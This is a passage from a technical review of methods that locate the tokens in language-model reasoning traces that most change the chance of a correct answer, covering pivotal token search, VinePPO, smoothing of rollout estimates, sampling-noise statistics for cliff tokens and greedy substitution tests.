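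The report's main illustration uses a threshold of 0.2 and a full scan instead of the search. GPT-4o generates 529 completions after each token of a solution to a MATH problem. The success probability starts at 0.31. It rises sharply when the model writes "negative", to which it gave a probability of 0.31, instead of its greedy choice, "product". A later token with a probability of 0.12 lowers the success probability again.

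Abdin and colleagues search only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions. With a gap of 0.2, this range also ensures that the search passes its first check, which is whether the success probability changes enough between the start and end of the answer. For example, a correct answer that starts at 0.9 ends at 1, so the change is only 0.1 and the search stops.

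The same check can make the method miss pivotal tokens whose effects cancel out, which is its main weakness. If the success probability falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and returns to 0.7 within one segment, the search discards the segment because the probability is the same at both ends. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the success probability moves almost entirely in one direction.

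Real traces often violate that condition. In the competition problem where Qwen3-4B recovered after writing "But wait", the success rate was 0.69 before the first cliff token and 0.80 after the recovery. The rates at the ends of that segment differ by only 0.11, so the search would discard the segment, including both cliff tokens. Of the traces in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff token, 47.2% had more than one. If the drops are large enough, the success rate must recover at least partly between them.

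### Training on pivotal tokens

Abdin and colleagues used the search to prepare data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. The responses are usually complete answers, so training also reinforces tokens that made no difference or did harm. In the GPT-4o example, the whole solution would be a good accepted response, but training on it would strongly reinforce the 0.12 token that lowered its chance of success.

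A pivotal pair avoids this because its prompt is the question plus the answer up to the pivotal position. The accepted response is a single token that raises the success probability, and the rejected response is one that lowers it. Abdin and colleagues take both tokens from rollouts that the search has already generated. Ko and colleagues built similar pairs from cliff tokens, but they sampled 64 rollouts for each of the ten most probable candidates, which adds 640 rollouts per position.

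A pivotal pair can teach a model to choose the approach that it carries out more reliably, even when the worse token isn't a mistake. In one of Abdin and colleagues' examples, the model can solve an equation by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies.

The first round of DPO used about 250,000 samples, mainly multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems. It raised the model's score on MATH from 77.1 to 80.5 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3 to 53.6. A second round used full-length responses that GPT-4o had judged. On its own, the second round raised MATH to 77.6 and GPQA to 52.4, while the two rounds together raised them to 80.4 and 56.1. The pivotal pairs from the first round thus account for nearly all the improvement on MATH. The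 score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell from 66.2 to 63.0 with either type of training.

It is harder to tell whether the benefit comes from targeting single tokens, because the two rounds also differed in their questions, how responses were judged, and the length of the pairs. A fairer comparison would train on complete answers from the same rollouts.

### Sampling only between reasoning steps

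Training can also use rollouts to reward helpful parts of an answer directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes better-than-average choices more likely, so it needs an estimate of how much better than average each choice is, called its advantage. When the only reward is for a correct final answer, the advantage is the prefix drop with its sign reversed. PPO usually gets the success probabilities from a second neural network, the value network, which learns to predict them during training.

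VinePPO replaces the value network with rollouts. To limit the computation, Kazemnejad and colleagues sample only at the boundaries between reasoning steps and give every token in a step the same advantage. In GSM8K answers, each line is a step. They split MATH answers at line breaks and punctuation, keep formulas intact where possible, and further divide steps longer than 100 characters, for instance at equals signs.

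They use nine rollouts per boundary by default. For a 220-token answer with steps of about 20 tokens, this means generating roughly 11,000 tokens, less than 1% of what a full scan with 64 rollouts per token needs. If the steps stay the same size, the number of generated tokens still grows with the square of the answer's length, but it is much smaller than for a full scan.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on both sets of problems. VinePPO reached a higher accuracy than PPO in all four cases, including DeepSeekMath on MATH, where PPO's accuracy was 42.8%. The rollouts made each round of training up to five times slower for the smaller model and up to twice as slow for the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for RhoMath and two-thirds for DeepSeekMath. It also needed no value network,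 which used 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Experiments with RhoMath also used one and three rollouts per boundary. Accuracy improved with each increase, and nine rollouts led to faster progress overall despite the extra sampling.

To check the estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 rollouts at each step of DeepSeekMath's answers and used the results as the reference. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of this reference. The value network's accuracy rose gradually to 65% during training, while VinePPO's was between 70% and 90%. For most of training, the value network was little better than chance at identifying which of five sampled next steps had the highest success probability.

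Nine rollouts can score so well only because most prefixes have success probabilities close to 0 or 1. For a prefix at 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, both off by more than 0.05. Near 0.5, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.24, which is larger than the drop that would make a token pivotal. Training can tolerate such errors because they average out over many answers, but identifying the important steps in one particular answer takes many more rollouts.

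### Pooling neighbouring positions

*Forking Fast* tests most or all positions but takes fewer rollouts at each, then combines the results from neighbouring positions. Combining them makes sense because most tokens are nearly certain and so can hardly change the outcome. Twenty rollouts from each of ten neighbouring positions may therefore be almost as informative as 200 rollouts from one.

The researchers follow Bigelow and colleagues' design, but vary the number of continuations per candidate and the spacing between tested positions. The smoothing then has three stages:

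1. A change-point algorithm called PELT divides the answer into segments, placing boundaries where the distribution appears to jump.
2. Within each segment, the method pools the answer counts from neighbouring positions and gives closer ones more weight. It never pools across a boundary, because that would blur a real jump.
3. Cross-validation chooses how readily to add a boundary, how to measure the fit of a segment and how widely to pool. With 20 continuations, for example, the method fits the curve to 16 and checks how well it predicts the other four, repeating this for five different splits.

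The data came from 100 multiple-choice questions in tinyMMLU, a small version of MMLU. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were tested at every token, and those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, were tested at every sentence. The reference curves used 200 continuations per candidate and took 1.77 billion tokens in total.

The researchers first checked how much of the unevenness in these curves was noise. On two questions with 1,000 continuations per candidate, they compared estimates from separate subsets of the continuations. The differences shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent samples. With enough sampling, the curves became smooth except at a few abrupt changes. Most of the small ups and downs in a scan with few continuations are therefore noise, which pooling can remove.

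They measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A distance of 0.05 means that five percentage points of probability are assigned to the wrong answers. The next table shows how many times more continuations an unsmoothed estimate would need to match the accuracy of a smoothed one.

| Tested positions | 5 continuations | 30 continuations | 100 continuations |
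|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, every token | 22.1 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama, every fourth token | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek, every sentence | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Sampling 30 continuations at every token of a Llama answer and smoothing the results is about as accurate as sampling 220 per token without smoothing. Smoothing helps less when the tested tokens are farther apart, because there are fewer close neighbours to pool, and it makes almost no difference with 100 continuations per position. After smoothing, the average error beyond the noise in the reference fell from 0.0265 with five continuations to 0.0056 with 100.

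Without smoothing, spacing the tests more widely gave better overall accuracy for the same number of generated tokens. With smoothing, it made little difference whether tokens were cut by testing fewer positions or by sampling fewer continuations. The researchers conclude that combining the two can reduce the number of generated tokens to about an eighth with only a small increase in error. For the 10,000-token answer, an eighth would still be 400 million tokens.

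The distribution changes little at most positions, so the averages are weaker evidence that smoothing helps near important tokens. Smoothing still helped near changes of at least 0.10 between neighbouring distributions, but its advantage largely disappeared when the threshold was 0.15. Near changes of at least 0.20, which occurred in 21 questions, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones.

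Spacing the tested tokens widely increased the error more near abrupt changes than elsewhere. With 30 continuations, the error near these changes rose from 0.067 when testing every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. The error levelled off at wider spacings, which *Forking Fast* interprets as a sign that the tests had missed the change altogether.

The segment boundaries matter for the same reason. Pooling without them kept at least 93% of the overall improvement but blurred the jumps. In one DeepSeek answer, leaving them out raised the error from 0.009 to 0.272. A method can therefore score well on average and still miss the tokens a study is meant to find.

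The method's uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. On the two questions used for development, its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time, so the researchers recommend using only the point estimates. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, with continuations of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. An autonomous AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

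The researchers suggest that future work choose positions during the analysis, so that more of the sampling goes to informative ones. Pivotal token search already does this in a simple way, but it never returns to a segment it has discarded. Testing a few positions inside the discarded segments would catch some of the falls and recoveries it now misses, with a small fraction of the sampling a full scan needs.

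## Sampling noise and the tests used to control it

A success rate estimated from rollouts is never exact, because a second set of rollouts from the same prefix would usually give a slightly different rate. With the number of rollouts most studies use, these chance differences can be as large as the drops researchers are looking for.

### The standard error of a success rate

Count each successful rollout as 1 and each failed one as 0. If the true success probability is p, the result of a single rollout has a variance of p(1 − p). The rollouts are independent, so averaging N of them divides the variance by N. The standard error, or SE, is the square root of the result:

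SE of a success rate = √[p(1 − p) / N].

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a success probability of p = 0.5 and N = 64 sampled continuations, it is 0.0625. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a prefix with even odds will usually produce between 24 and 40 successes out of 64.

A prefix drop is the difference between two such estimates, and each has its own error. The two sets of rollouts are independent, so their variances add:

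SE of a drop = √[p(t−1)(1 − p(t−1)) / N + p(t)(1 − p(t)) / N].

If the success probability is 0.5 on both sides of a token, 64 rollouts per side give a standard error of 0.088 for the difference between them. A token that changes nothing will often appear to raise or lower the success probability by nine percentage points. The standard error is smaller when the success probability is near 0 or 1. For example, it is 0.039 when the probability is 0.95 on both sides. At any success probability, halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

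### How many rollouts it takes to detect a drop

In a one-sided 5% test, a drop counts as real if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, because chance alone produces a drop that large only 5% of the time. With 64 rollouts per position and success probabilities near 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.145.

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real drop of a given size. If the true drop equals the cut-off, the power is only 50%, since the estimate is equally likely to land on either side. For 80% power, the true drop d has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the cut-off:

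d = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(0.5 / N), which gives N ≈ 3.09 / d².

| True drop | Rollouts needed per position |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 77 |
| 0.10 | about 310 |
| 0.05 | about 1,240 |

With 64 rollouts, the smallest drop that the test detects 80% of the time is about 0.22. With the 30 continuations per candidate that Bigelow and colleagues used, a similar calculation gives 0.32. Scans of this size can find tokens with large effects, but they will miss many of the smaller ones.

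### When every rollout fails

The formula for the standard error breaks down if all the rollouts fail. Putting the estimate of zero in place of p gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to ask how high the true probability could be. All N rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to say "I don't know" when none of a group of sampled answers is correct, uses this limit. The limit is 31% after 8 failures, 17% after 16 and 4.6% after 64.

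Lin and colleagues call a token critical if all 64 rollouts from it fail and the success rate stays below 5% after every later token. If the true success probability were 4%, all 64 rollouts would still fail about 7% of the time. The second condition makes it unlikely that the probability stays at 4%, but can easily miss one that stays at 0.5%. Success after a critical token is therefore very rare, but may still be possible.

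### A cut-off smaller than the noise

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, applied a related method to the prompt instead of the answer. They used CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They ran GPT-5.2 on each question 100 times, then another 100 times for each token in the question, with only that token removed.

Some of the effects were too large for sampling noise to explain. On one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced the accuracy from 100% to about zero. On a nearly identical question, the original accuracy was only 8%, and removing any one of many tokens raised it, in some cases to nearly 100%. Clarke and colleagues see these changes as evidence that the model relies on superficial patterns in the questions.

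The smaller effects are much less certain. The study's figures label number tokens, percentage signs and the word that sets the direction of the question, plus any other token whose removal changed the accuracy by at least 0.04. That cut-off only decides which labels to print, but a reader could mistake it for a significance test. At an accuracy of 0.5, the standard error of a difference between two sets of 100 runs is 0.071, so a token with no effect would pass the cut-off about 60% of the time. At an accuracy of 0.08, it would pass more than a third of the time. Detecting a change of 0.04 with 80% power could take about 1,930 runs per version of the prompt.

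The comparisons for each question also share one set of baseline runs. If the measured baseline accuracy is five points too low, removing any token will appear five points more helpful than it is. Extra baseline runs are an efficient way to reduce this error because they improve every comparison for that question.

### Testing hundreds of positions

A full scan repeats the test at every token. If the success probability stays at 0.5 throughout a 200-token answer, testing at the 5% significance level will still flag about 10 false drops.

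Neighbouring drops are also not independent, because the estimate after one token is also the estimate before the next. Suppose three consecutive positions have 32, 42 and 31 successes out of 64, although the true probability is 0.5 at all of them. The high count in the middle creates a false rise of 0.16 followed by a false fall of 0.17, and both exceed the cut-off of 0.145. A count of 42 or more should occur once or twice in 200 positions. An unusually low count creates a false fall followed by a false rise, which looks like a mistake that the model immediately corrected.

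False alarms matter more when real drops are rare. Suppose only one of the 200 tokens really lowers the success probability, from 0.65 to 0.35. The 5% test will detect it about 97% of the time, but it will also flag about 10 others, so more than 90% of the flagged tokens will be false alarms. Reading the flagged tokens is unlikely to reveal which drop is real, because one can usually think of a reason why a particular word might have mattered.

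### How the cliff token study sets its threshold

Ko and colleagues designed their definition of a cliff token with sampling noise in mind. They object to fixed thresholds, such as the 0.2 that Abdin and colleagues used for pivotal tokens, because a fixed threshold takes no account of how uncertain each estimate is. They flag a token if

measured drop > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE,

and calculate the standard error from the two measured success rates. They applied this rule to all 1,610 traces, which came from three Qwen3 models, three Llama models and Gemma-3-4B.

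The threshold is 0.18 when one of the success rates is zero or one, and it rises to 0.24 in the middle of the scale. The number of successes therefore has to fall by 12 to 16 out of 64.

The added 0.1 makes the rule much stricter than an ordinary 5% test. If the success probability stays at 0.5, a measured drop of 0.24 is 2.7 standard errors and occurs by chance about 0.3% of the time. The 200 unchanged positions would then produce about 0.6 false alarms instead of 10.

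However, the rule misses more real drops. It detects a fall from 0.65 to 0.35 about 76% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary test. If each 200-token answer had one such drop, nearly half of the flagged tokens would still be false alarms. A drop has to be about 0.31 for the rule to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a drop of 0.2 that often would take about 300 rollouts per position.

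Raising the base from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the number of cliff tokens from 709 to 202, and a base of 0.3 left 120. Ko and colleagues kept 0.1 because 0.2 missed many tokens that they considered clear triggers of failure. But the drop shows that most of the cliffs passed the original threshold by a small margin, where false alarms are most common.

Cliff tokens were more frequent in wrong answers than in correct ones for every model except Llama-3.2-1B. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the drops in estimated success probability from one prefix to the next add up to more in a wrong answer. Llama-3.2-1B may be an exception because 52.5% of its wrong answers never reached an estimated success probability of 0.18, so they couldn't contain a cliff.

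The study divides cliffs into three types:

- **Deterministic:** the token was the model's top choice, and the entropy was below 0.056. These made up 9% to 48% of cliffs, depending on the model.
- **Uncertain:** the token was the top choice, but the entropy was higher. These made up 25% to 42%.
- **Sampled-off:** the model drew a token other than its top choice, at higher entropy. These made up 18% to 62%.

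In both the Qwen3 and Llama families, the largest model had a higher share of deterministic cliffs and a lower share of sampled-off cliffs than the smallest. Ko and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their errors come less from unlucky sampling and more from choices they make with near certainty.

### Measuring the same drops again

A scan selects tokens with large measured drops. This favours positions where the estimate before the token came out too high, or the one after it too low. New rollouts don't share those errors, so the drop will usually be smaller when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean.

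The delete-or-keep test shows how much the drops shrink when they are measured again, using fresh rollouts from either side of a trace's first cliff token. In 21 traces where Llama-3.1-8B answered GSM1K problems incorrectly, the rate fell from 0.60 to 0.23. The 95% confidence interval for that drop of 0.37 is 0.23 to 0.50, so these traces clearly contained real drops. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, Ko and colleagues measured an average drop of only 0.02, from 0.38 to 0.36, even though every cliff token had been selected for a measured drop of at least 0.18.

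The Qwen3-4B figure comes from only four traces, and its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.13. More rollouts from the same traces would have narrowed that interval only a little. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a theoretical study of tracing failures back to earlier steps, shows that if rollout outcomes have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of rollouts is worth no more than 1/ρ independent ones. Rollouts from the same trace are correlated when the aim is to estimate an average over many traces. Ko and colleagues account for this by calculating their intervals with a method that resamples whole traces, then rollouts within them.

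The last column below combines the results for all 358 traces with a cliff token to give a larger sample. It averages the drops in correct and wrong answers on all three benchmarks, weighted by the number of traces.

| Model | Cliffs with base 0.1 | Cliffs with base 0.2 | Deterministic share with base 0.1 | Average drop with fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 29 | 48% | 0.08 |
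| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 11 | 45% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 14 | 44% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 24 | 30% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 43 | 22% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 40 | 17% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 41 | 9% | 0.26 |

The average drop over all the traces is 0.19, about the same as the minimum needed for selection. For the Llama models, the drops mostly held up. For Gemma and the Qwen3 models, the average fell below that minimum, which suggests that many of their cliffs were false positives.

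Ko and colleagues also compared cliff tokens with Lin and colleagues' critical tokens by deleting one or the other from wrong answers and sampling 64 new continuations. They scored an answer zero if it had no token of the kind being deleted. Deleting the first cliff token led to a higher success rate than deleting a critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the success rate was 0.43 with the cliff token deleted and 0.12 with the critical token deleted.

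This result is less informative than it seems, because a cliff can't come after the critical token. Restarting before the model has lost most of its chance of success will nearly always score better than restarting afterwards. Deleting the entire answer might score even higher, without identifying any particular token. The delete-or-keep test is better evidence that a cliff token did harm, because both sets of rollouts start from nearly the same point.

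### Near-certain tokens flagged as cliffs

The averaging identity provides a separate check on the cliffs. When entropy is below 0.056, the top token has a probability above 0.99, so its true prefix drop can be at most 0.01. Every deterministic cliff has a measured drop of at least 0.18, so at least 0.17 of each drop must be sampling noise or some other error.

The rollout settings make the limit stricter. Ko and colleagues sampled with a top-p cut-off of 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the model. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches the cut-off, and discards the rest. A token with a probability above 0.99 reaches the cut-off alone, so every rollout from the position before a deterministic cliff should begin with that token. The two sets of rollouts are then equivalent, and the true drop is zero.

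The model-by-model shares imply that about 207 of the 709 cliffs (29%) were deterministic. Nearly all of these must be false alarms as measurements of a prefix drop. This is an inference from the published figures. Ko and colleagues instead treat deterministic cliffs as real failures that the model is almost certain to produce.

Sampling noise could plausibly produce this many. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, that would take about 65,000 near-certain tokens with a success probability around 0.5, or an average of 40 per trace. Other faults may contribute. For example, if the software passes a prefix to the model as text, it may split the last few characters into different tokens from the original.

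Noise also affects tokens that aren't near-certain. Near-certain tokens are 64% to 78% of all tokens, so if the other tokens had the same false-alarm rate, the total would be roughly 290 false alarms, about 40% of all the cliffs. This estimate is rough because uncertain tokens may tend to occur at different success probabilities, where the false-alarm rate is different.

The delete-or-keep results would be the most direct check, but the study doesn't break them down by type. The comparison between models supports the inference. The four models with the highest deterministic shares in the table have the smallest drops with fresh rollouts. They also lost more of their cliffs when the base rose to 0.2, as expected if more of those cliffs were false alarms. However, there are only seven models, and the three with low shares are all Llama models, so some other difference between the families could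 explain the pattern.

It isn't clear whether the study calculated entropy before or after applying the temperature, but this doesn't affect the argument. All the temperatures were 1 or lower, so applying them could only raise the top token's probability or leave it unchanged.

Six cliff tokens that the study left out count against the claim that the true drop is exactly zero. They weren't the model's top choice even though the entropy was below 0.056, so the model should never have been able to draw them with the stated top-p settings. The recorded probabilities must therefore have differed from those used for sampling in at least a few cases. If the cut-off wasn't working, the limit of 0.01 would still hold.

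This also changes how we should read two of the study's other findings. At 44 of the 46 deterministic cliffs from Qwen3-8B, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B favoured the same token, and Qwen3-8B did likewise at all 37 cliffs from Qwen3-0.6B. Ko and colleagues see this as a failure pattern that the models share. But two models from the same family will probably agree on most near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a word, whether or not they cause failure. The higher share of deterministic cliffs in larger models may also reflect false alarms, which would make up more of the total if those models have fewer real drops.

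Sampling 64 fresh rollouts on each side of all 207 tokens would settle whether the drops are due to chance. If the drops remained, chance could not explain them. The test would take about 26,500 rollouts, roughly as many as a full scan of two 200-token answers.

### Training on cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues also tested whether the three types of cliff are useful for training. They scanned answers to the 7,473 problems in the GSM8K training set and built preference pairs for DPO. Each pair had a cliff token as the rejected response and, as the accepted response, another token at the same position whose estimated success probability didn't make it a cliff. They call the method Cliff-DPO.

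They trained a separate version of each of three models on each type of cliff. The table below gives the average accuracy on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500. The "equal data" columns show the results after they cut the uncertain and sampled-off sets to the same number of training tokens as the deterministic set.

| Model | Untrained | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Uncertain, equal data | Sampled-off, equal data |
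|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 69.6 | 71.7 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 56.7 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |

With all the data, deterministic cliffs were the least useful type for every model. Ko and colleagues say this is because a near-certain choice is hard to change. Training lowered the probability of deterministic cliff tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points, compared with up to 4.99 points for uncertain cliff tokens. The result is also consistent with most deterministic cliffs being false alarms, since the rejected tokens would then have little wrong with them.

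The training results are weak evidence for either explanation. Most of the advantage of the other types disappeared with equal amounts of data. For Llama-3.2-1B, the deterministic version then did best on GSM8K and GSM1K, but not on MATH500. Deterministic cliffs also improved the two smaller models slightly, which might be unexpected if the labels were mostly noise. Some of the accepted tokens may have been better by chance, or even poorly chosen pairs may help a small model a little. Training a control on randomly chosen near-certain tokens could help separate these possibilities.

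### Ways to reduce false alarms

The improvement that takes the least compute uses the probabilities the model has already calculated. A token with a probability above 0.9 can't have a prefix drop above 0.1, so a search for larger drops can skip it. When the rollouts use a top-p cut-off, the search can skip every token whose probability reaches that cut-off. The success probability stays the same throughout a run of such tokens, so pooling all the rollouts from that run gives a more precise estimate.

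A stricter test can then allow for the number of remaining positions. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole answer to about 5%. It works whether or not the tests are independent, so the shared estimates aren't a problem. For 200 positions, a measured drop has to be at least about 3.5 standard errors to pass, or roughly 0.3 with 64 rollouts. Detecting a true drop of 0.2 with 80% power then takes about 230 rollouts per position instead of 77.

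Retesting the flagged positions with new rollouts is usually more efficient. In the example with one real drop among 200 tokens, the ordinary 5% test flags about 11 positions. Retesting those with 64 new rollouts on each side adds 11% to the number of rollouts. On average, about half a false alarm remains, and the real drop passes both tests about 94% of the time. The cliff threshold leaves a similar number of false alarms but finds the real drop only 76% of the time. The second test must use only the new rollouts, because including the old ones would carry over the luck that helped get the positions flagged.

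The averaging identity also offers a more precise way to estimate the drop itself. Let q be the token's probability under the sampling settings, s the success probability after it, and m the success probability when the model has to write something else. The identity then becomes

prefix drop = (1 − q) × (m − s).

We can estimate m by blocking the token, as Lin and colleagues did, and s by keeping it. Since q is already known, the only noise comes from m and s, and the formula multiplies it by 1 − q. For a token with a probability of 0.9, 64 rollouts on each side give a standard error of at most 0.009 instead of 0.088. For a token with a probability of 0.5, detecting a drop of 0.2 takes about 19 rollouts on each side instead of 77. The ordinary method is less efficient because many of its rollouts from before the token produce that same token again. But rollouts with a blocked token can't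 also serve as the ordinary estimate for a neighbouring position, so this works best on a short list of candidates.

A search can also distribute its rollouts unevenly, starting with a few at every position and adding more where the result is unclear. Emadi reaches a similar conclusion about where to check the intermediate steps of a long process. If every step obscures the effect of earlier ones equally, evenly spaced checks protect best against the worst case. Otherwise, the checks should be closer together where information is lost fastest.

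A search that uses more rollouts at some tokens than at others needs a fixed stopping rule. If researchers keep adding rollouts until a drop is significant at the 5% level, each extra test raises the probability of a false positive. They can avoid this by setting the number of stages in advance and using fresh rollouts for the final test.

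## Testing each token with one or two greedy continuations

In October 2025, Ruan and colleagues proposed Critical Token Fine-tuning (CFT), which uses a yes-or-no test for each token and takes less computation than estimating a probability. The test replaces the token, lets the model continue greedily, and checks whether the final answer is still correct. CFT then trains the model only on the tokens whose replacement makes the answer wrong.

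### How the test works

The test needs a greedy answer that is correct. Ruan and colleagues run greedy decoding on the 7,473 problems in the GSM8K training set and discard the wrong answers. For every token in the remaining answers, they take these steps:

1. Find the second and third most probable tokens at that position.
2. Put each one in place of the original token, keeping the earlier text.
3. Let the model continue greedily from each substitute to a final answer.
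4. Label the original token critical if both final answers are wrong.

The model rewrites everything after the substitute, so it has a chance to adapt or correct itself.

Suppose the model's greedy answer is "The pens cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars, so Maya gets 20 − 8 = 12 dollars back". The table shows made-up results for four of its tokens.

| Original token | Second choice | Third choice | Critical? |
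|---|---|---|---|
| The | "She" leads to 16, wrong | "Maya" leads to 12, right | No |
| cost | "are" leads to 12, right | "total" leads to 12, right | No |
| 8 (the price) | 6 leads to 14, wrong | 9 leads to 11, wrong | Yes |
| 12 | 14 stays in the answer, wrong | 8 stays in the answer, wrong | Yes |

The price is critical because the model carries either wrong digit into the subtraction. "The" isn't critical because one of its two substitutes still leads to the right answer. The 12 is critical because it is the final answer, and hardly any text follows in which the model could correct it.

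Only the substitute token needs a new continuation. Let g(w) be 1 if the greedy continuation after token w ends in the correct answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The substitution effect of replacing the original token a with b is g(b) − g(a). Continuing greedily after a would reproduce the rest of the original answer, which is correct, so g(a) is always 1. The effect is therefore 0 if the continuation after b ends in the correct answer, and −1 if it doesn't.

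This shortcut works only for greedy answers. A sampled answer can contain later tokens that greedy decoding would not choose, so a greedy continuation from the middle of it could end differently.

### Greedy decoding doesn't always repeat itself

The same model can give different greedy answers to the same prompt. Ko and colleagues evaluated their untrained models three times with greedy decoding, and the accuracy varied slightly, with standard errors of up to 0.54 percentage points. They attribute this to low-precision arithmetic and to how the software batches requests. Both can change the rounding of the scores, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. More individual answers may have changed than the accuracy figures suggest, because an answer that becomes correct offsets one that becomes wrong.

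In the greedy test, g(a) might therefore not be 1 if someone ran the continuation. A substitute could also appear to fail because of a near-tie much later in the text. Continuing from the original token as well would show how often this happens, but it would require a third continuation per position. A random sample of positions would be enough to estimate the error rate.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measures this kind of noise with a sampled version of the substitution test. The model writes eight answers to each GSM8K problem at a temperature of 0.7. At selected positions, the researchers sample the same number of continuations after the original token and after its best alternative, then subtract the alternative's success rate from the original's. This gives the substitution effect with its sign reversed. They repeat the estimate with the same random seeds but different ways of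 returning the model to that point in the text, so any difference between the estimates comes from how the model resumed the text.

That study tests at most five positions per answer, and only where the most probable token is less than about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. This rules out any token with a probability above 0.73, so the study would skip the 8 in Maya's answer. Ruan and colleagues test every token, however certain the model was.

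### What the test costs

Generating two continuations from every position of a T-token answer takes about T² tokens, compared with 32T² for 64 rollouts per position. The greedy test therefore needs 1/32 as many tokens, but the total still grows with the square of the answer's length.

| Method | Tokens for a 220-token answer | Tokens for a 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 64 rollouts at every token | 1.5 million | 3.2 billion |
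| Two greedy continuations at every token | 48,000 | 100 million |
| One greedy continuation at every token | 24,000 | 50 million |
| Pivotal token search, one pivotal token | 70,000 | 5 million |

The greedy test generates fewer tokens than pivotal token search for the short answer, but about 20 times as many for the long one, because the search skips most positions.

Under this rule, if the second most probable token leads to the right answer, the original token can't be critical, so there is no need to test the third. The drawback is that the tests have to run in two rounds.

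Ruan and colleagues report that the greedy test runs more than 25 times faster for Qwen2.5-7B when it generates continuations in batches instead of one after another. The time falls from 13.29 to 0.50 hours per 1,000 answers on eight A100 GPUs. The speed-up comes from batching, which sampled rollouts can use too. If each token took the same time to generate, 64 batched rollouts per position would take about 16 hours per 1,000 answers.

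The gain from batching also depends on the model. It was 26- to 27-fold for the three Qwen models, whose answers averaged 222 to 241 tokens, but about 7-fold for OLMo2-7B and 4-fold for Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers averaged 85 to 90 tokens. Longer answers have more positions to test, so they fill larger batches.

The test is fast enough to label a whole training set. At 0.50 hours per 1,000 answers, labeling all 6,014 correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B takes about three hours. This is roughly 14 GPU-seconds per answer. Ko and colleagues' full scan took 0.56 GPU-hours per GSM1K trace, about 140 times as much. The number of continuations explains a factor of 32, and the rest must come from differences in the answers, models and software.

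### Which tokens the test labels critical

Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending on the model. The last column below multiplies this share by the average length.

| Model | Correct greedy answers | Average length | Critical share | Critical tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5,314 (71.1%) | 234.5 | 9.46% | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,014 (80.5%) | 221.7 | 7.67% | 17 |
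| Qwen3-8B | 6,332 (84.7%) | 240.5 | 6.71% | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,851 (51.5%) | 85.1 | 9.75% | 8 |
| OLMo2-7B | 5,283 (70.7%) | 90.0 | 11.61% | 10 |

The share of critical tokens falls from the least accurate Qwen model to the most accurate. Stronger models may recover more often after a bad substitute token, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Numbers make up over 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, over 70% for OLMo2-7B and over 50% for Llama-3.1-8B. Words come second, at about 9%, 15% and 25% respectively. Among non-critical tokens, words are the largest group in all three models, at more than 45%.

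This is expected from a substitution test on arithmetic problems, because a wrong digit usually carries through the rest of the calculation, while a different verb or connective rarely changes the result. Each number in the final answer is also likely to be critical, even if producing it took no reasoning. Tokenization may explain part of the difference between the models, because Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits while Llama 3 keeps up to three digits together. A three-digit result can therefore count as three critical tokens for Qwen2.5 but only one for Llama 3.

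These results don't apply to Lin and colleagues' critical tokens, which come from wrong answers.

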